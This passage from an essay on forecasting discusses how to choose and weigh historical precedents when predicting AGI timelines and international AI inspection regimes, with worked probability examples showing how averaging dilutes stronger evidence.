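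A reader of the dialogue suggests separating how powerful AI can become from how much progress a small team will make towards it. There may be no useful precedents for the first, but there are many for the second, and they suggest the team will make very little progress. The same division helps with the inspection body. Governments have often bargained over who may inspect what, and AI doesn't change everything about how they bargain, so past cases should be more useful for forecasting what governments will do about AI than what AI will be able to do.

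### Few cases, chosen by people with a view

Some forecasters have enough past cases to test their choice of reference class. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) tried different ways of selecting similar companies, checked which had best predicted past sales growth, and used that one. One of the resulting classes contained 1,073 firms. Nobody can do this for AGI, because there are no earlier AGIs to test a class on.

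People who cite only a few precedents can easily choose ones that suit them. Suppose there are ten plausible precedents for an AI agency, of which four ended with inspectors and six without. There are four ways for an advocate of the agency to pick three that all ended with inspectors, and 20 ways for a sceptic to pick three that all ended without them. Three precedents that agree are therefore weak evidence unless we know how they were chosen.

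Even a careful forecaster has this problem. Davidson says he sometimes used his sense of a reasonable final probability to limit the inputs, which is a sensible way to catch absurd results but makes the output less independent of what he already believed. Besides fixing the criterion in advance, forecasters who disagree could each choose half of the cases. They should also publish the forecast with each case left out in turn. In the inspection body example, this would show that the argument for yes depends entirely on nuclear technology.

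### Disputed and slow outcomes

A precedent needs a known outcome, and the precedents used for AI often lack one. Hatz cites a study by Katja Grace that rates the success of Szilárd's secrecy campaign as limited or ambiguous at best. An expert who has to match the campaign to "secrecy worked" or "secrecy failed" will probably pick the answer that fits the forecast they already have. Splitting the case between the two outcomes would be more honest, as would leaving it out and checking whether the forecast changes.

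The forecast itself can be just as hard to score. If companies let foreign inspectors in voluntarily, or if an international body can inspect data centres but not the companies' offices, forecasters on both sides will claim they were right about the inspection body. The administrator has to decide beforehand which arrangements count.

Slow outcomes also keep people from learning. Forecasters can make dozens of predictions about the coming year and compare them with the results by the time it ends. Someone who makes one ten-year forecast each year will have no results for a decade and only ten after 19 years, which is too few to measure calibration. They can practise on shorter questions about AI, but their results may not show how well they forecast over ten years.

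### When no precedent fits

Kokotajlo thinks it is backwards to claim that, because no one has ever seen AGI arrive, any attempt to understand it must rely on the outside view. Past cases would be far more useful, he argues, if AGI had arrived many times before. Davidson admits that very few technologies, and possibly none, have an impact comparable to AGI's.

Adding precedents doesn't help if they all lack the feature that matters. No earlier technology could do the work of the researchers who develop it. If AI can do that on a large scale, forecasts based on railways, electricity and the internet may all underestimate the pace of change for the same reason, so their agreement would be weak evidence.

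A forecaster can allow for this by reserving some probability for the case where none of the precedents applies. Suppose the precedents imply a 20% chance of some event, and the forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that they are irrelevant. The precedents then contribute 0.7 × 20%, or 14 percentage points. The total could be anywhere from 14% to 44%, depending on how likely the event is if the precedents are irrelevant, which has to be estimated from evidence about AI itself.

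### Wider uncertainty or diluted evidence?

Wider uncertainty is right when good precedents disagree and nothing else can settle which is the better guide. If the classes that might include AGI differ greatly in difficulty, Davidson recommends spreading the probability more widely over how hard AGI could be. He does this in his model by lowering a second input, the number of *virtual successes*, which controls how fast the model changes its estimate after each failure.

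Being less certain about how hard AGI is can move a forecast away from 50%. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, expressing that uncertainty by reducing the virtual successes from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 6.4%. The wider spread gives more weight to the possibility that AGI is extremely hard, and 64 years of failure then count more strongly in favour of that possibility. A forecaster who responds to conflicting precedents by just moving every answer towards 50% may end up further from the truth.

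Precedents make forecasts worse when they dilute better evidence. Kokotajlo criticises people who make one forecast from past cases and another from what they know about AI, then average the two with weights chosen by intuition. He says the forecasting tournaments didn't teach this method.

Suppose that AI systems have solved one in ten comparable tests within a year of publication. Halfway through the latest test's first year, a new system gets most of the questions right. Suppose this result is 20 times as likely if AI will solve the test by the end of that year as it is if AI won't. The past cases give starting odds of 1:9, and the new result raises them to 20:9, a probability of 69%.

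A forecaster who averages would instead take the 95% that the new result implies on its own, starting from even odds, and the 10% that past cases imply, and get about 52%. If three more precedents also imply 10% and each estimate gets equal weight, the average drops to 27%, although nobody has learned anything new about the test. The forecaster will feel more balanced after consulting four precedents. But if 69% is the well-calibrated answer, saying 27% in cases like this worsens the average Brier score by (0.69 − 0.27)², or about 0.18.

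A forecaster can test whether a precedent adds information or only dilutes what the other precedents provide by asking how the forecast would change if the precedent had turned out differently. If the Soviet Union had accepted the Baruch Plan, an international inspectorate for AI would look considerably more likely, because rivals would once have agreed to one at the start of an arms race. The forecast would not change if Britain had set up its electricity board ten years later, so that precedent should get no weight.
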